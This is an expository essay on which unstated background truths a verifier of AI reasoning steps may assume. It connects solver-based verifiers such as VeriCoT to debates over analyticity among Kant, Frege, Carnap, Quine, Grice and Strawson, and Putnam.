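# Which background truths may a verifier take for granted when it checks an AI's reasoning?

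## What must a verifier assume before it can call a step valid?

Language models often write out their reasoning in steps before they give an answer. A verifier is a program, sometimes working with people, that judges whether each step follows from what came before it. Logic alone rarely settles this, because most steps also depend on things the reasoner never wrote down, such as that a father is a parent or that Tuesday comes after Monday. A verifier that takes none of them for granted will reject nearly every step. The background is the set of statements that a verifier may use even though the reasoner did not state them. Deciding what belongs in it is partly an engineering problem and partly a philosophical one, since many of these statements seem true simply because of what their words mean, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a real category.

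*Local Textual Inference* (Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, 2005) uses "Bill murdered John, so Bill killed John" as a simple case of what a computer should be able to conclude from a text. The inference is not formally valid, though hardly any English speaker would object to it. An inference is formally valid when its conclusion follows from logical form alone, whatever the non-logical words mean. Here the conclusion depends on the meanings of "murdered" and "killed", which are non-logical words, unlike "not", "and", "if" and "all".

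Hitchcock's *Enthymematic Arguments* (1985) gives a test for formal validity that needs no symbols. An argument fails the test if consistently replacing its content words with others of the same category can produce true premises and a false conclusion. "Wellington defeated Napoleon, so Wellington killed Napoleon" has a true premise and a false conclusion, so the Bill inference, which has the same form, is not formally valid.

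If the verifier adds the premise "Whoever murders someone kills them", the Wellington version needs the matching premise "Whoever defeats someone kills them". That premise is false, so the Wellington version is no longer a counterexample. No other substitution gives one either, so the inference with the added premise is formally valid. Whether the verifier can call the original step valid depends on whether it was entitled to add that premise.

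Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Hitchcock translates Aristotle's example in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*. To show that an athlete named Doreius has won a contest with a crown as its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympics. The audience already knows that the Olympics award crowns and supplies that premise itself.

Such arguments can also be described as material inferences, which have no missing premise and are good because of the content of their non-logical words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the example "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, therefore Peter is Greg's cousin", which anyone who understands family words can see is right. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars also counted "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" as a material inference. That connection comes from experience of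 rain and streets, and it can fail if someone has covered the street.

Hitchcock came to prefer this second description. He points out that people reasoning something out for themselves have no sense of having left out a premise, and no audience to leave it out for. On his view, the sentence about the Olympics works as a licence to take the step. This is probably right about people, but it changes less for a verifier than one might expect. Hitchcock still requires an acceptable generalization behind the step, one that would also hold in cases that never happened, so someone has to accept "whoever murders someone kills them" whether it serves as a premise or as a licence.

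### Validity relative to a background

A step from premises P to a conclusion C is valid relative to a background B when P and B together entail C, written P ∪ B ⊨ C. This means that C cannot be false when everything in P and B is true. The Bill inference is invalid when B is empty but valid when B contains the sentence about murder.

Current verifiers work roughly this way. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model split every step into the context it uses, the unstated knowledge it relies on and the new conclusion. A program then checks whether the context and unstated knowledge together entail the conclusion.

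Checking a step requires autoformalization and a solver. Autoformalization uses a machine, nowadays usually a language model, to translate ordinary language into a formal language. It might turn the Bill inference into Murdered(bill, john) and Killed(bill, john). A solver is a program that decides whether formulas are consistent with one another or entail one another. To test a step, it searches for a situation in which the premises, the background and the *negation* of the conclusion are all true. If no such situation exists, the step is valid.

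With an empty background the solver quickly finds one for Bill and John: the pair stands in the relation Murdered, and nothing stands in the relation Killed. This looks absurd to a human reader, but to the solver the two names are only labels, and it would treat R1 and R2 in the same way. Add the formula ∀x∀y (Murdered(x, y) → Killed(x, y)), that is, "for any x and y, if x murdered y then x killed y", and the situation disappears. (Solvers do sometimes fail to reach an answer. Hu and colleagues give such steps partial credit, on the ground that a step may exceed what the solver can decide without being wrong.)

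A verifier can get that formula from a person, a language model, or an ontology, which in computing is a formal vocabulary for a domain, with axioms relating its terms. Many ontologies are mostly hierarchies of general and more specific terms. WordNet, a lexical database of English, is similar but less strict. Zaenen and colleagues note that a program can look up "murder" there and find that it means "kill" with some further conditions.

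The direction of the relation matters. "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John", by the contrapositive of the same background sentence. The reverse entailment fails, since Bill may have killed John by accident. A program that recorded only that "murder" and "kill" are closely related words would get some of these inferences wrong.

### How much background to allow

The strictest policy is to allow no background truths, leaving B empty. The verifier then takes no position on anything except logic, which is attractive if it is meant to be a neutral judge. But few arguments would pass. Hitchcock sampled arguments from scholarly books and from calls to radio talk shows, and found that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones.

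A language model's reasoning can also fail most of the time when the verifier may not add premises. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, built a verifier that looks for supporting premises whenever a step does not follow from what the model has already established. They tested it with and without this search on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. On ProofWriter, a set of puzzles made of small collections of facts and rules, 3.3% of reasoning chains passed without the search and 45.2% with it. The figures were 2.9% and 25.3% on biomedical questions, and 0.6% and 15.2% on tax law questions. The model's final answers were right about 76 to 81% of the time on all three, so most of the rejected chains had reached the correct answer.

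These numbers do not measure an empty background exactly. The search also pulls premises out of the source documents, and those premises count as P rather than B. But the stripped-down version was lenient with steps that just reported a fact from a document or from common sense. The program checked only that those steps were consistent with the rest. The gap is wide enough that neither point changes the conclusion much.

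At the other extreme, a verifier could add any background assumption it needs, but then it could make every step valid. In classical logic, premises P and background B together entail conclusion C exactly when B alone entails "if P then C". That conditional is therefore the weakest addition that can close the gap, and it is always available. Hitchcock gives the example "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia." This argument becomes formally valid once the verifier adds an "if" sentence with the sum as its first half and the claim about the capital as its second.

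Requiring the added assumptions to be true does not solve the problem. On the usual logical reading, an "if" sentence is true whenever its second half is true, so "if X, then Ulan Bator is the capital of Mongolia" is true for any X. A verifier that could assume every truth would therefore pass every step with a true conclusion, even when the premises are irrelevant.

Some restrictions on background knowledge solve part of this problem. The same problem arises in textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one piece of text implies another. The guidelines for the *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), run by NIST, the US standards institute, let systems combine the text with prior knowledge but ruled out cases where the knowledge alone entails the conclusion. That rule blocks the Ulan Bator argument, because prior knowledge includes the fact that two plus two equals four,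 which together with the added conditional entails the conclusion about the capital without the text.

A rule against assumptions that entail the conclusion by themselves does not block another of Hitchcock's examples, that Samantha is trustworthy because she has red hair. The assumption "If Samantha has red hair, she is trustworthy" entails the conclusion only when combined with the premise that she has red hair. It is also consistent with that premise, so a consistency check would not reject it either.

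Hitchcock would rather treat the Samantha argument as an enthymeme with a false assumption than reject it as illogical, because he distrusts theories that present factual objections as logical ones. His view has some merit, since a verifier that adds the conditional and displays it at least shows the user what to disagree with. But such a verifier is useless to anyone who wants a pass or a fail, because everything passes.

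That leaves a restricted background, so the verifier needs a rule for which premises to admit. Requiring general statements instead of one-off conditionals helps, but it can still leave more than one candidate. In the Doreius example, either "Everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest" or "The Olympics are a crowned contest" closes the gap, but they are not equivalent. Hitchcock notes that the first would be true even if the Olympics gave no crowns, provided that athletes had to win a crowned contest elsewhere before they could compete. The verifier needs a further standard to choose between them. Aristotle's standard was what everybody knows.

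### "Admit only what is true by meaning"

The most natural standard is stricter than Aristotle's. A sentence is analytic if it is true, or can be known to be true, just from the meanings of its words. Otherwise it is synthetic, and its truth also depends on how the world is. *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts "All pediatricians are doctors" with "All pediatricians are rich". Someone who understands both sentences can wonder whether all pediatricians are rich, but it is hard to know what it would mean to doubt that they are all doctors.

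"All pediatricians are doctors" is not a truth of pure logic, since "All mice are cats" has the same form and is false. The logician Gottlob Frege proposed replacing words with their definitions. Replacing "pediatricians" with "doctors who specialize in children" gives "All doctors who specialize in children are doctors", which stays true however its content words are consistently replaced. The same method works on the murder sentence if "murder" means killing under certain further conditions, because whoever kills someone under those conditions kills them.

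This is why the rule is so appealing. If a background statement becomes a truth of logic once the definitions are in place, adding it brings in no new information about Bill, John or anything else, so the verdict is still about the step. Under Hitchcock's similar 1985 definition, an argument is deductively valid if it is already formally valid or can be made so by adding premises that are true by definition. Rudolf Carnap proposed writing such premises into a formal language as "meaning postulates".

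Even simple arguments need carefully stated background assumptions. Hitchcock's example is "Today is Monday, because yesterday was Sunday". He suggests adding that yesterday is the day before today, that Sunday is the day before Monday, and that the days before identical days are identical. Taken literally, the last assumption says that one day cannot have two different days immediately before it, but the argument needs the converse, that one day cannot come immediately before two different days. A human reader supplies the right principle without noticing, but a solver would find a situation in which today and Monday are different days that both follow Sunday, and would reject the argument.

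The more serious problem is that the rule excludes facts about the world. Aristotle's argument fails under the rule because the meaning of "Olympics" does not include the fact that the Olympics award crowns. Any step that relies on the unstated fact that Baghdad is in Iraq also fails, although Zaenen and colleagues thought it pointless to bar a language-understanding program from using a fact like that. They were also unsure how to classify some knowledge. For example, it was not clear to them whether the existence of leap years is a fact about language or about the world, but they wanted programs to have it either way.

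Much of the confusion here comes from treating three questions about a background statement as one: whether it is true, whether it is true by meaning, and whether the verifier may use it unstated. Almost any combination of answers is possible. "Water is H₂O" is true, and many philosophers hold that it could not have been otherwise, but chemists had to discover it, so it is not true by meaning. A verifier checking chemistry homework may still use it without stating it. If Frege was right that arithmetic is analytic, every theorem of arithmetic is true by meaning, but a student asked to prove one may not assume it. In an introductory mechanics problem, the student may assume without saying so that the pulley has no friction, even though every real pulley has some.

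An example from Feng and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell which question is at issue. Their verifier accepts the step from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" after adding the premise that someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The program labels this premise common sense, but it seems to be about what "age" means. It is true on the usual way of counting and false in the traditional Korean count, where a newborn is already one year old and Charlie is 19. Feng and colleagues have a second language model judge whether such premises are "acceptable", and Hu and colleagues check for much the same thing. A judge could reasonably take "acceptable" to mean that the premise is true, that it follows from the meaning of the words, or that the reasoner may leave it unsaid.

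## Is the line between meaning and fact discovered or decided?

A verifier that takes for granted only statements that are true by meaning needs a way to identify them. They may form a category that anyone could discover by studying the language carefully enough, or someone may have to decide which statements belong, as a legislature sets a voting age. Rudolf Carnap took the second view for formal languages. Willard Van Orman Quine, his most influential critic, argued that such a decision does not explain what it is for a statement to be true by meaning. Both were reacting to two older accounts.

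Immanuel Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), called a judgment analytic when its predicate is contained, perhaps covertly, in the concept of its subject. His example is "All bodies are extended", since the concept of a body includes taking up space. "All bodies are heavy" is synthetic, because the concept of a body doesn't include weight and we need experience to connect the two. Quine later objected that this definition leaves "contained in" as a metaphor and covers only sentences with a subject and a predicate. A verifier would also want to take for granted "If Bob is married to Sue, then Sue is married to Bob", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it is hard to say which concept contains which there.

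Frege uses proof where Kant used containment. On his account, a sentence is analytic if it can be proved from logic and the definitions of its words. He wanted this method mainly for arithmetic. In a letter that Heck (2019) quotes, Frege reports that he can use it to prove the first principles of computation, which most people had regarded as unprovable axioms. His account covers more than Kant's because his logic handles relations, but it works only where there are definitions. "If something is red, then it is coloured" seems as analytic as any sentence, yet nobody can complete the definition "red means coloured and ..." without using "red".

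### Carnap's postulates

In *Meaning Postulates*, Carnap (1952) asks for less than a definition. He starts with two sentences, "Fido is black or Fido is not black" and "If Jack is a bachelor, then he is not married". Understanding either sentence is enough to establish its truth, but only the first is a truth of logic.

He then builds a small formal language with the predicates Bachelor, Married, Raven and Black. Its logic uses state-descriptions, each of which completely describes one way things could be. For every simple sentence, a state-description includes either that sentence or its negation. With one person, Jack, and only the predicates Bachelor and Married, there are four: Jack is both, only a bachelor, only married, or neither. A truth of logic holds in all four. "If Jack is a bachelor, then he is not married" is false in the one where he is both, so logic alone does not establish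 it.

Carnap's remedy is a meaning postulate, which in current notation is ∀x (Bachelor(x) → ¬Married(x)). It excludes the state-description in which Jack is both a bachelor and married, and the sentence holds in the three that remain. Carnap defines a sentence as analytic in the language when the postulates logically imply it, or equivalently, when it holds in every state-description in which they hold. The postulate does not define "bachelor", since it leaves out, for example, that bachelors are men. A language with a predicate for men would need another postulate for that. But a postulate only has to state a one-way relation, so one can also make "whatever is red is coloured" analytic.

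Implication relative to the postulates is then the same as validity relative to a background B, where B is the set of postulates. A verifier that gives a solver the premises and background therefore already checks for implication in Carnap's sense, whether or not its designers accept his philosophy.

Postulates can also govern relations, which matter a great deal for checking arguments about time, size or family. Carnap's example is "warmer". He postulates that if x is warmer than y and y is warmer than z, then x is warmer than z, and that nothing is warmer than itself. It follows that two things cannot each be warmer than the other, because the first postulate would then make each warmer than itself, which contradicts the second. The designer has to write down only the two postulates, and the solver can derive consequences like this one.

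### Who knows which postulates to add?

Carnap says that whether "bachelor" and "married" exclude each other in a formal language "is not a matter of knowledge but of decision" for the language's author. Knowledge of how English speakers use the two words may influence an author who wants the language to reflect English, but it does not oblige the author to add anything to the language.

It is harder to say whether the language should include ∀x (Raven(x) → Black(x)). Carnap finds the everyday word "raven" rather vague, and he sees no point in an elaborate study, by introspection or statistics, of whether it entails "black". He thinks the language's author should just decide how to use the predicate. The author could give it a meaning so strong that nothing non-black could be a raven, or a weaker one that allows for a white raven, even though the author would be very surprised to find one.

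The step from "Rex is a raven" to "Rex is black" is valid in the language with the postulate that all ravens are black and invalid in the one without it. In the first language, the factual question moves into the premise, because nobody can establish that Rex is a raven, in the sense that requires being black, without checking his colour.

Carnap also noticed that an author can accidentally make a factual claim while defining a word. Suppose a licensing office adopts two rules for the word "qualified". Anyone who passes the written test is qualified, and anyone who fails the road test is not. Each rule looks like a harmless part of a definition, but together they entail that nobody passes the written test and fails the road test, which is almost certainly false. Carnap describes this pattern in symbols and replaces such a pair with the weaker postulate that both rules hold if no such person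 exists. This adds no facts, but one such driver is enough to leave the word with no rules at all. A verifier's designer could at least use a solver to check whether the rules for a new word entail anything that does not contain the word.

### Tolerance

Carnap could leave so much to the author because of his principle of tolerance, which allows anyone to build any formal language they wish, provided they state its rules clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology* dates the principle's first explicit statement to 1932 and quotes the best-known version, "In logic, there are no morals." Carnap built one language that suited mathematicians who accept an existence claim only when someone can construct an example, and a richer one for classical mathematics and physics. He declined to call either the correct one. He later wrote that people should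 test linguistic forms by their success or failure in practical use instead of prohibiting them in advance.

On Carnap's view, a verifier's designer can use a postulate without proving that it captures the true meaning of an English word. She may count age in the usual way or in the traditional Korean way, and a colleague who chooses differently has built a different tool without contradicting her. But she must publish her postulates to meet Carnap's one condition. A verifier that takes its background truths from a language model's unrecorded judgments of what is "acceptable" does not meet it.

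Even under Carnap's principle of tolerance, an inconsistent list is useless, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so the verifier would pass every step. Kurt Gödel objected that Carnap would need to prove his languages consistent, and no consistent language with enough mathematics can prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, convincingly, that Carnap needed his languages to be consistent but didn't need to prove that they were. If a contradiction turned up, the list's author would change the postulates.

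### Quine's circle

Carnap's paper was partly a response to Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Quine does not dispute truths of logic there, such as "No unmarried man is married". He challenges the account of "No bachelor is married", which Frege's method turns into a truth of logic only if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. The account therefore depends on what makes two expressions synonyms.

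Quine argues that definitions usually rely on existing synonymy rather than create it. Dictionary editors define "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because they believe that speakers already use the two expressions alike, so the entry cannot be what makes them synonyms. Scientists and philosophers who sharpen a word go further, but they still have to preserve its use in the clear cases, which again assumes some sameness of meaning. Quine makes an exception for new symbols introduced purely as abbreviations. In those cases the definition does create the synonymy, and he wishes that every case were as easy to understand.

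Quine then considers whether synonyms are expressions that can replace each other in any sentence without changing whether it is true. He sets aside trivial failures, such as "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters", and asks whether passing this test would guarantee sameness of meaning. It would if the language contains the word "necessarily" in a suitable sense. "Necessarily all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true, so if "unmarried men" can replace the second "bachelors", "Necessarily all and only bachelors are unmarried men" is also true. But this works only if "necessarily" applies to analytic statements alone, so anyone who relies on it must already understand "analytic".

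Without such a word, the test is too weak. Suppose that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and every creature with a kidney has a heart. In a language with only predicates, "and", "not", "all" and the like, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" can then replace each other in any sentence without changing whether it is true, although they differ in meaning. Solvers usually work in languages of this kind, so they use a formula linking hearts to kidneys in the same way as one linking bachelors to unmarried men.

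So we need synonymy to explain analyticity, necessity to explain synonymy, and analyticity to explain necessity. Quine compares this to "a closed curve in space". Russell (2014), in *Quine on the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, illustrates the problem with such a circle using two invented words. A strice is a number that divides a grison with no remainder, and a grison is a number that a strice divides with no remainder. Someone could learn both definitions and still not know whether 7 is a strice.

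Russell also explains why Quine thought necessity depended on analyticity. The empiricists he was arguing with explained necessity as truth by meaning, so they could not also use necessity to explain truth by meaning. Many philosophers have since separated the two, which removes one link in the circle, but the test still fails. If water is necessarily H₂O, then "water" and "H₂O" can replace each other after "necessarily", although "Water is H₂O" is not true by meaning.

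### Why a list headed "analytic" does not explain the word

Quine says he does not know whether "Everything green is extended" is analytic. He thinks he understands "green" and "extended" well enough, so he blames the word "analytic". The example proves little by itself, since people can also hesitate over whether a large shrub is a tree, and that doesn't make "tree" a defective word. But a verifier's designer will constantly meet premises that are hard to classify as analytic or not, such as the premise that someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year.

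Quine argues that replacing vague English with a precise artificial language does not explain what makes a statement analytic. Suppose a designer builds a language, L₀, and publishes a list of statements headed "analytic in L₀". Readers can see which statements are on the list, but they don't learn what sets those statements apart, because the heading uses the word that needs explaining.

The list of L₀'s analytic statements explains "analytic-in-L₀" as a single label but leaves "analytic in" unexplained. Similarly, someone who has never met the word "capital" and learns only that the label "capital-of-France" goes with Paris can use that label correctly, but cannot work out the capital of Peru or say what Paris has that Lyon lacks. Quine suggests calling the class of listed statements K, so that nobody mistakes its name for an explanation. Anyone could pick out other classes of statements,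 M or N, from the same language, and nothing in the list shows why K should be called analytic and M should not.

Changing the heading to "semantical rules" does not explain what makes a statement a semantical rule, beyond its appearing under that heading. In a paragraph he added for the 1961 edition, Quine makes the same point about "postulate". Asking which truths of a language are its postulates is like asking which points in Ohio are starting points, since any point can be one for someone who sets out from there.

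Carnap's defenders can accept most of this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carnap vs. Quine on the Analytic-Synthetic Distinction*, Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus distinguish analyticity in existing languages, in constructed languages generally, and in one particular constructed language. They agree that Quine raises real doubts about existing languages, and that Carnap never produced a general definition for constructed ones. But Carnap did define analyticity exactly for almost every particular language he built, and Quine's argument doesn't affect those definitions. They compare Carnap to the logician Alfred Tarski, who defined truth for particular formal languages without defining "true in L" for every L, and nobody considers Tarski's work useless for that reason.

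This seems right as far as it goes. A verifier works with one particular language, in which "follows from this list" has a definite meaning. But the designer can't use the list's heading as a reason for anyone else to accept what is on the list.

### Whether any statement is safe from revision

Quine's other main argument is that experience never tests a statement on its own, a view called holism. If a thermometer reading contradicts a prediction, a scientist can give up the prediction, but can also blame the thermometer, its calibration or the physics behind its design. The conflict shows only that something in the scientist's whole set of beliefs has to change. Quine uses this argument against defining an analytic statement as one that experience confirms no matter what happens.

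Quine concludes from it that people can keep any statement if they make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision, not even a law of logic. He mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement of the form "p or not p" is true. On this view, people are more reluctant to give up some statements than others. They would give up a belief about brick houses on Elm Street much sooner than a law of logic or arithmetic, which they would give up last, if ever.

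Definitions are also open to revision. Quine granted that people lay them down, but in a later essay, which Russell quotes, he called conventionality "a passing trait" that belongs to the act of laying down a sentence and does not stay with the sentence afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by supposing that Newton had stipulated "force equals mass times acceleration" as his definition of force. Whether later physicists should keep the equation would still have depended on how well the surrounding theory worked. Physicists did revise the definition of kinetic energy after Einstein.

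Holism has weak points too. The same entry notes that Quine gives no real argument for extending it from physics to mathematics and logic. Scientists have almost never revised mathematics because of an experiment. Einstein's theory is the usual counterexample, but he argued only that non-Euclidean geometry, which mathematicians had developed in the nineteenth century, describes actual space better. Standard theories of how evidence supports a hypothesis also treat the truths of logic and mathematics as certain from the start. And people's reluctance to revise a sentence doesn't match whether they find it analytic. Hardly anyone would give up "There have been black dogs", which nobody thinks is true by meaning, but people could easily change "A fortnight is two weeks" if they cared to.

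Russell rejects every premise of the argument from holism that nothing is analytic, including the premise that a statement's meaning consists of the evidence for and against it. She still finds it plausible that people choose a logic as a whole theory. A student might accept excluded middle in a first course, drop it when a second professor points to vague sentences that seem neither true nor false, and return to it after finding the weaker logic awkward to use. Logic could still be true by meaning, since the meanings may be hard to work out. Holism therefore suggests that marking a statement "true by meaning" is a poor reason to stop checking it, even though it does not show that no statement is true by meaning.

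### When the text is ordinary English

Carnap's principle of tolerance lets us decide where the line between meaning and fact falls in a language that someone has built. It therefore covers a verifier's choice of formal language, but it does not make the translation from English into that language correct.

Carnap (1955) says in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* that claims about what ordinary words mean are empirical hypotheses. He imagines linguists studying a German speaker called Karl. One translates *Pferd* as "horse" and another as "horse or unicorn". Watching how Karl labels real animals will never show who is right, because there are no unicorns. But a linguist can show him a picture of a horse with a horn and ask whether he would call it a *Pferd*. Sometimes Karl will have no answer to such questions. For example, he has probably never decided whether *Mensch*, the word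 for a human being, would apply to a creature halfway between man and lion.

Written text is even harder to judge, because it cannot answer questions. Carnap observes that the oldest chemistry books describe many properties of water without indicating which of them define it. A reader cannot tell from the book alone which statements were analytic for its author. Most of what a verifier reads probably also fails to indicate which statements are analytic.

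The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty on Quine's behalf. The linguist asks Karl to judge possible cases, and his answers depend on what he takes "possible" to mean. If it means logically possible, a married bachelor is possible. If it means imaginable, someone who has never studied physics may reject curved space. The linguist needs Karl to take it as "possible, given what the words mean", but what the words mean is what the test was supposed to find out. This looks serious if the test has to define sameness of meaning without circularity, but less so if a designer only wants some evidence about how people use a word.

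For English text, then, Carnap's reply lets a verifier conclude only that the step is valid if the writer used the words as the postulates require, and whether the writer did so is a question of fact.

Suppose a zoo reports that its raven Rex is an albino and not black. A verifier whose language includes the raven postulate translates this as Raven(rex) and ¬Black(rex), which contradicts the postulate. If the verifier checks for consistency, it will flag the zoo's report as contradictory. If it doesn't, it will pass any conclusion the zoo draws, because a contradiction entails everything. The zoo has made no mistake. The designer was free to give "Raven" its strong meaning, but the verifier should not have translated the zoo's word with that predicate.

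Carnap did not think he and Quine disagreed about any fact. According to the philosopher Howard Stein's account of a 1951 discussion in Chicago, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap said they differed over whether building formal languages or working with the looser language people already have would be more fruitful for science. He thought both programmes should go ahead, and that if he and Quine could live for two hundred years they might agree on which had done better. A verifier that translates English into logic relies on Carnap's programme being fruitful, even though the text it receives is written in the ordinary language that Quine's programme works with.

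### What a verifier loses if Quine is right

The verifier can keep its list of background truths and still compute what follows from them and the premises together, and "valid relative to this list" means what it did before. Quine's exception for abbreviations also covers any term that a document introduces as shorthand for a longer phrase, at least while that document is under discussion.

On Quine's view, a designer cannot use the rule "admit only what is true by meaning" to choose the verifier's background truths, because nobody has said how to test whether a statement is true by meaning. She would have to admit statements for other reasons, such as that no reader would dispute them, that the evidence for them is overwhelming, or that the task allows them.

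If Quine is right, the verifier's operators also can no longer claim that a pass concerns only the reasoning. That claim assumes that some background statements add no information about the world, but Quine denies that the truth of a single statement divides into a part due to language and a part due to fact. A pass that uses "Whoever murders someone kills them" would then depend on accepting that sentence, just as a pass that uses "Baghdad is in Iraq" depends on accepting that one. Quine can agree that the sentence about murder is much safer to accept, but for him the difference is one of degree.

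If Quine is right, a user who rejects a background statement is also harder to dismiss. The operators can't answer that the statement is true by meaning and the user has misunderstood the words. They can answer only that giving it up would cause more trouble than keeping it. That answer is easy to defend for bachelors but not for ravens, and in the zoo's case the sensible revision is to drop the postulate. A verifier that treats its postulates as beyond question will never flag the postulate, because it allows for errors only in the report.

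## What can still be called true by meaning after Quine?

Quine persuaded many philosophers that nobody had explained what truth by meaning is, but fewer that there was nothing to explain. His critics have since defended several narrower versions of the idea, and a verifier's designer can use each one as a rule for deciding which statements the verifier may take for granted. Even an ordinary sentence like "Cats are animals" qualifies under some of these rules and not others.

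### Agreement about new cases

In *In Defense of a Dogma*, Grice and Strawson (1956) point out that people who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree about where to apply them, and even hesitate over the same sentences. They also agree about sentences that nobody has classified for them, so they can't be relying only on a memorized list. Grice and Strawson think this is enough to show that the words mark some distinction, whether or not anyone can define it.

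They explain the distinction with two imagined conversations. In one, a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic. His listener doesn't believe him, but would have to accept the claim if the child explained the theory and answered questions about it. In the other, the man says that the three-year-old is an adult, and he means this literally, not that the child is unusually sensible or has stopped growing. The listener's disbelief soon gives way to a suspicion that the man doesn't know what "adult" means.

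By this criterion, a verifier may take a statement for granted if speakers would fail to understand someone who denied it. It may assume "Whoever murders someone kills them" but not "Baghdad is in Iraq", because we would understand someone who denied the second statement and think they were wrong.

A designer can at least test the rule on people. But listeners judge a sentence in its context, while a solver needs a formula that holds in every context. "No three-year-old is an adult" is false of dogs, so a verifier that assumed it would find a contradiction in a vet's accurate report that a three-year-old dog is an adult.

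Grice and Strawson also answer Quine's complaint that he couldn't tell whether "Everything green is extended" is analytic. They suggest asking instead whether it is *true*. We still hesitate, because usage hasn't settled whether a point of green light counts as extended, so the unclear word is "extended", not "analytic". The same question can help a designer who can't classify a premise. In the premise about ages and birth years, the unclear word is "age".

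Grice and Strawson accept that people could give up any sentence, but distinguish finding out that it is false from changing what its words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who proposes a better test for polio, which doesn't change the meaning of "polio", and a feminist who proposes calling unmarried women bachelors, which does change the meaning of "bachelor". Grice and Strawson allow that in parts of science it may be pointless to ask which kind of change has happened.

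Pigden argues in *Two Dogmatists* that the agreement proves much less. Philosophers of the 1950s could have sorted new sentences by knowing that "analytic" covered synonymies, logic, arithmetic and a few other kinds of truth, even if those kinds had nothing important in common. Pigden blames this grouping on the logical positivists, including Carnap, who wanted all knowledge of the world to come from science and so had to account for mathematics in some other way.

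A designer could use a mixed category if people sorted sentences into it reliably, though she could not give a single reason for everything in it. The bigger problem is that Grice and Strawson were describing people who already used the philosophical terms, and did not test whether other speakers would agree as well.

### Words with one criterion

Hilary Putnam, in *The Analytic and the Synthetic* (1962), thought Quine was wrong about "All bachelors are unmarried", but that truths of this kind were too trivial to support any philosophy. *Analytic Truths* (Nimtz 2003) sets out the theory of meaning behind this view. "Bachelor" is a one-criterion word because people have a single accepted standard for applying it, being an unmarried man. A word like "crow" is associated with a cluster of properties. "Energy" is a law-cluster word, whose meaning comes from many scientific laws together. Physicists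 can abandon any one of those laws and still be talking about energy, so Putnam denied that even "e = ½mv²" is analytic, although a textbook may introduce it as a definition.

Pigden quotes Putnam's conditions for an analytic statement:

- It says that something is an A if and only if it is a B, where A is a single word.
- It has no exceptions, and it gives a criterion for being an A.
- People accept and use no other criterion for A.
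- A is not a law-cluster word.

Putnam also counts whatever follows from such statements as true by meaning, so "No bachelor is married" qualifies. Pigden points out that the truths of logic then qualify too, since they follow from anything. That may be a problem for Putnam's account, but it doesn't affect a verifier, because its solver already uses logic.

Read strictly, the rule leaves out much that a verifier needs. "Whatever is red is coloured" fails for the same reason it does under Frege's method, and Carnap's postulates for "warmer" also lack the required form.

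Even "bachelor" has competing definitions. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, defines it as "man who has never been married", while most of the literature uses "unmarried man". A divorced man who hasn't remarried is a bachelor only on the second definition, so the step from "Tom is divorced" to "Tom is not a bachelor" is valid only on Putnam's. Both definitions entail that bachelors are unmarried, so a designer who adds just that one-way statement, as Carnap recommended, doesn't have to choose between them.

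Nimtz objects that if a set of laws fixes what "energy" means, as the cluster theory says, dropping one of the laws should change the meaning. It would also be analytic that something is energy exactly when it satisfies the whole set, which is hardly trivial. Nimtz still thinks analytic truths about things like crows and energy are harmless, but defends this with a different theory of meaning.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned the idea of a single criterion. Anyone who can identify a bachelor by his sex and marital status can also ask the man's friends, or notice that he lives alone and spends his evenings in singles bars. Fodor suggested that the real criterion is the method the others depend on, since asking his friends works only if somebody knows the man's status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that doctors probably once could recognize polio only by paralysis and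 its other usual symptoms, and every other method depended on that one. Yet "All polio cases exhibit paralysis" wasn't true by meaning, and is in fact false.

### Robot cats

"Cats are animals" looks about as safe as "Bachelors are unmarried". Putnam asks us to imagine discovering that cats are, and always have been, robots controlled from Mars. If we can, understanding "Cats are animals" isn't enough to guarantee that it is true.

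The linguist and philosopher Jerrold Katz answered that in this story there would turn out to be no cats. Putnam replies in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that people would naturally say "Cats have turned out to be robots", and that "There are no cats in the world" would be a very odd way to report this. Putnam is probably right about how people would talk, since an owner who had just learned this would still say that her cat was on the sofa.

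Putnam's explanation is that we use "cat" for whatever shares the underlying nature of the things we have been calling cats, even if we don't know what that nature is. He treats most nouns similarly. In an example he takes from Rogers Albritton, pencils turn out to be organisms.

By this time Putnam had also begun to doubt his one-criterion words. He asks whether pediatricians could turn out to be Martian spies and not doctors. Anyone who says yes has to give up "All pediatricians are doctors" as the standard example of a truth by meaning. He thinks words like "hunter", which just means one who hunts, come closest to having a single criterion.

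The example of the spies is less convincing than the example of the robots. If the woman at the clinic turned out to have no medical training, most people would say she had only been posing as a pediatrician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a science can investigate what cats or polio really are, but no science investigates the hidden nature of bachelors or fortnights.

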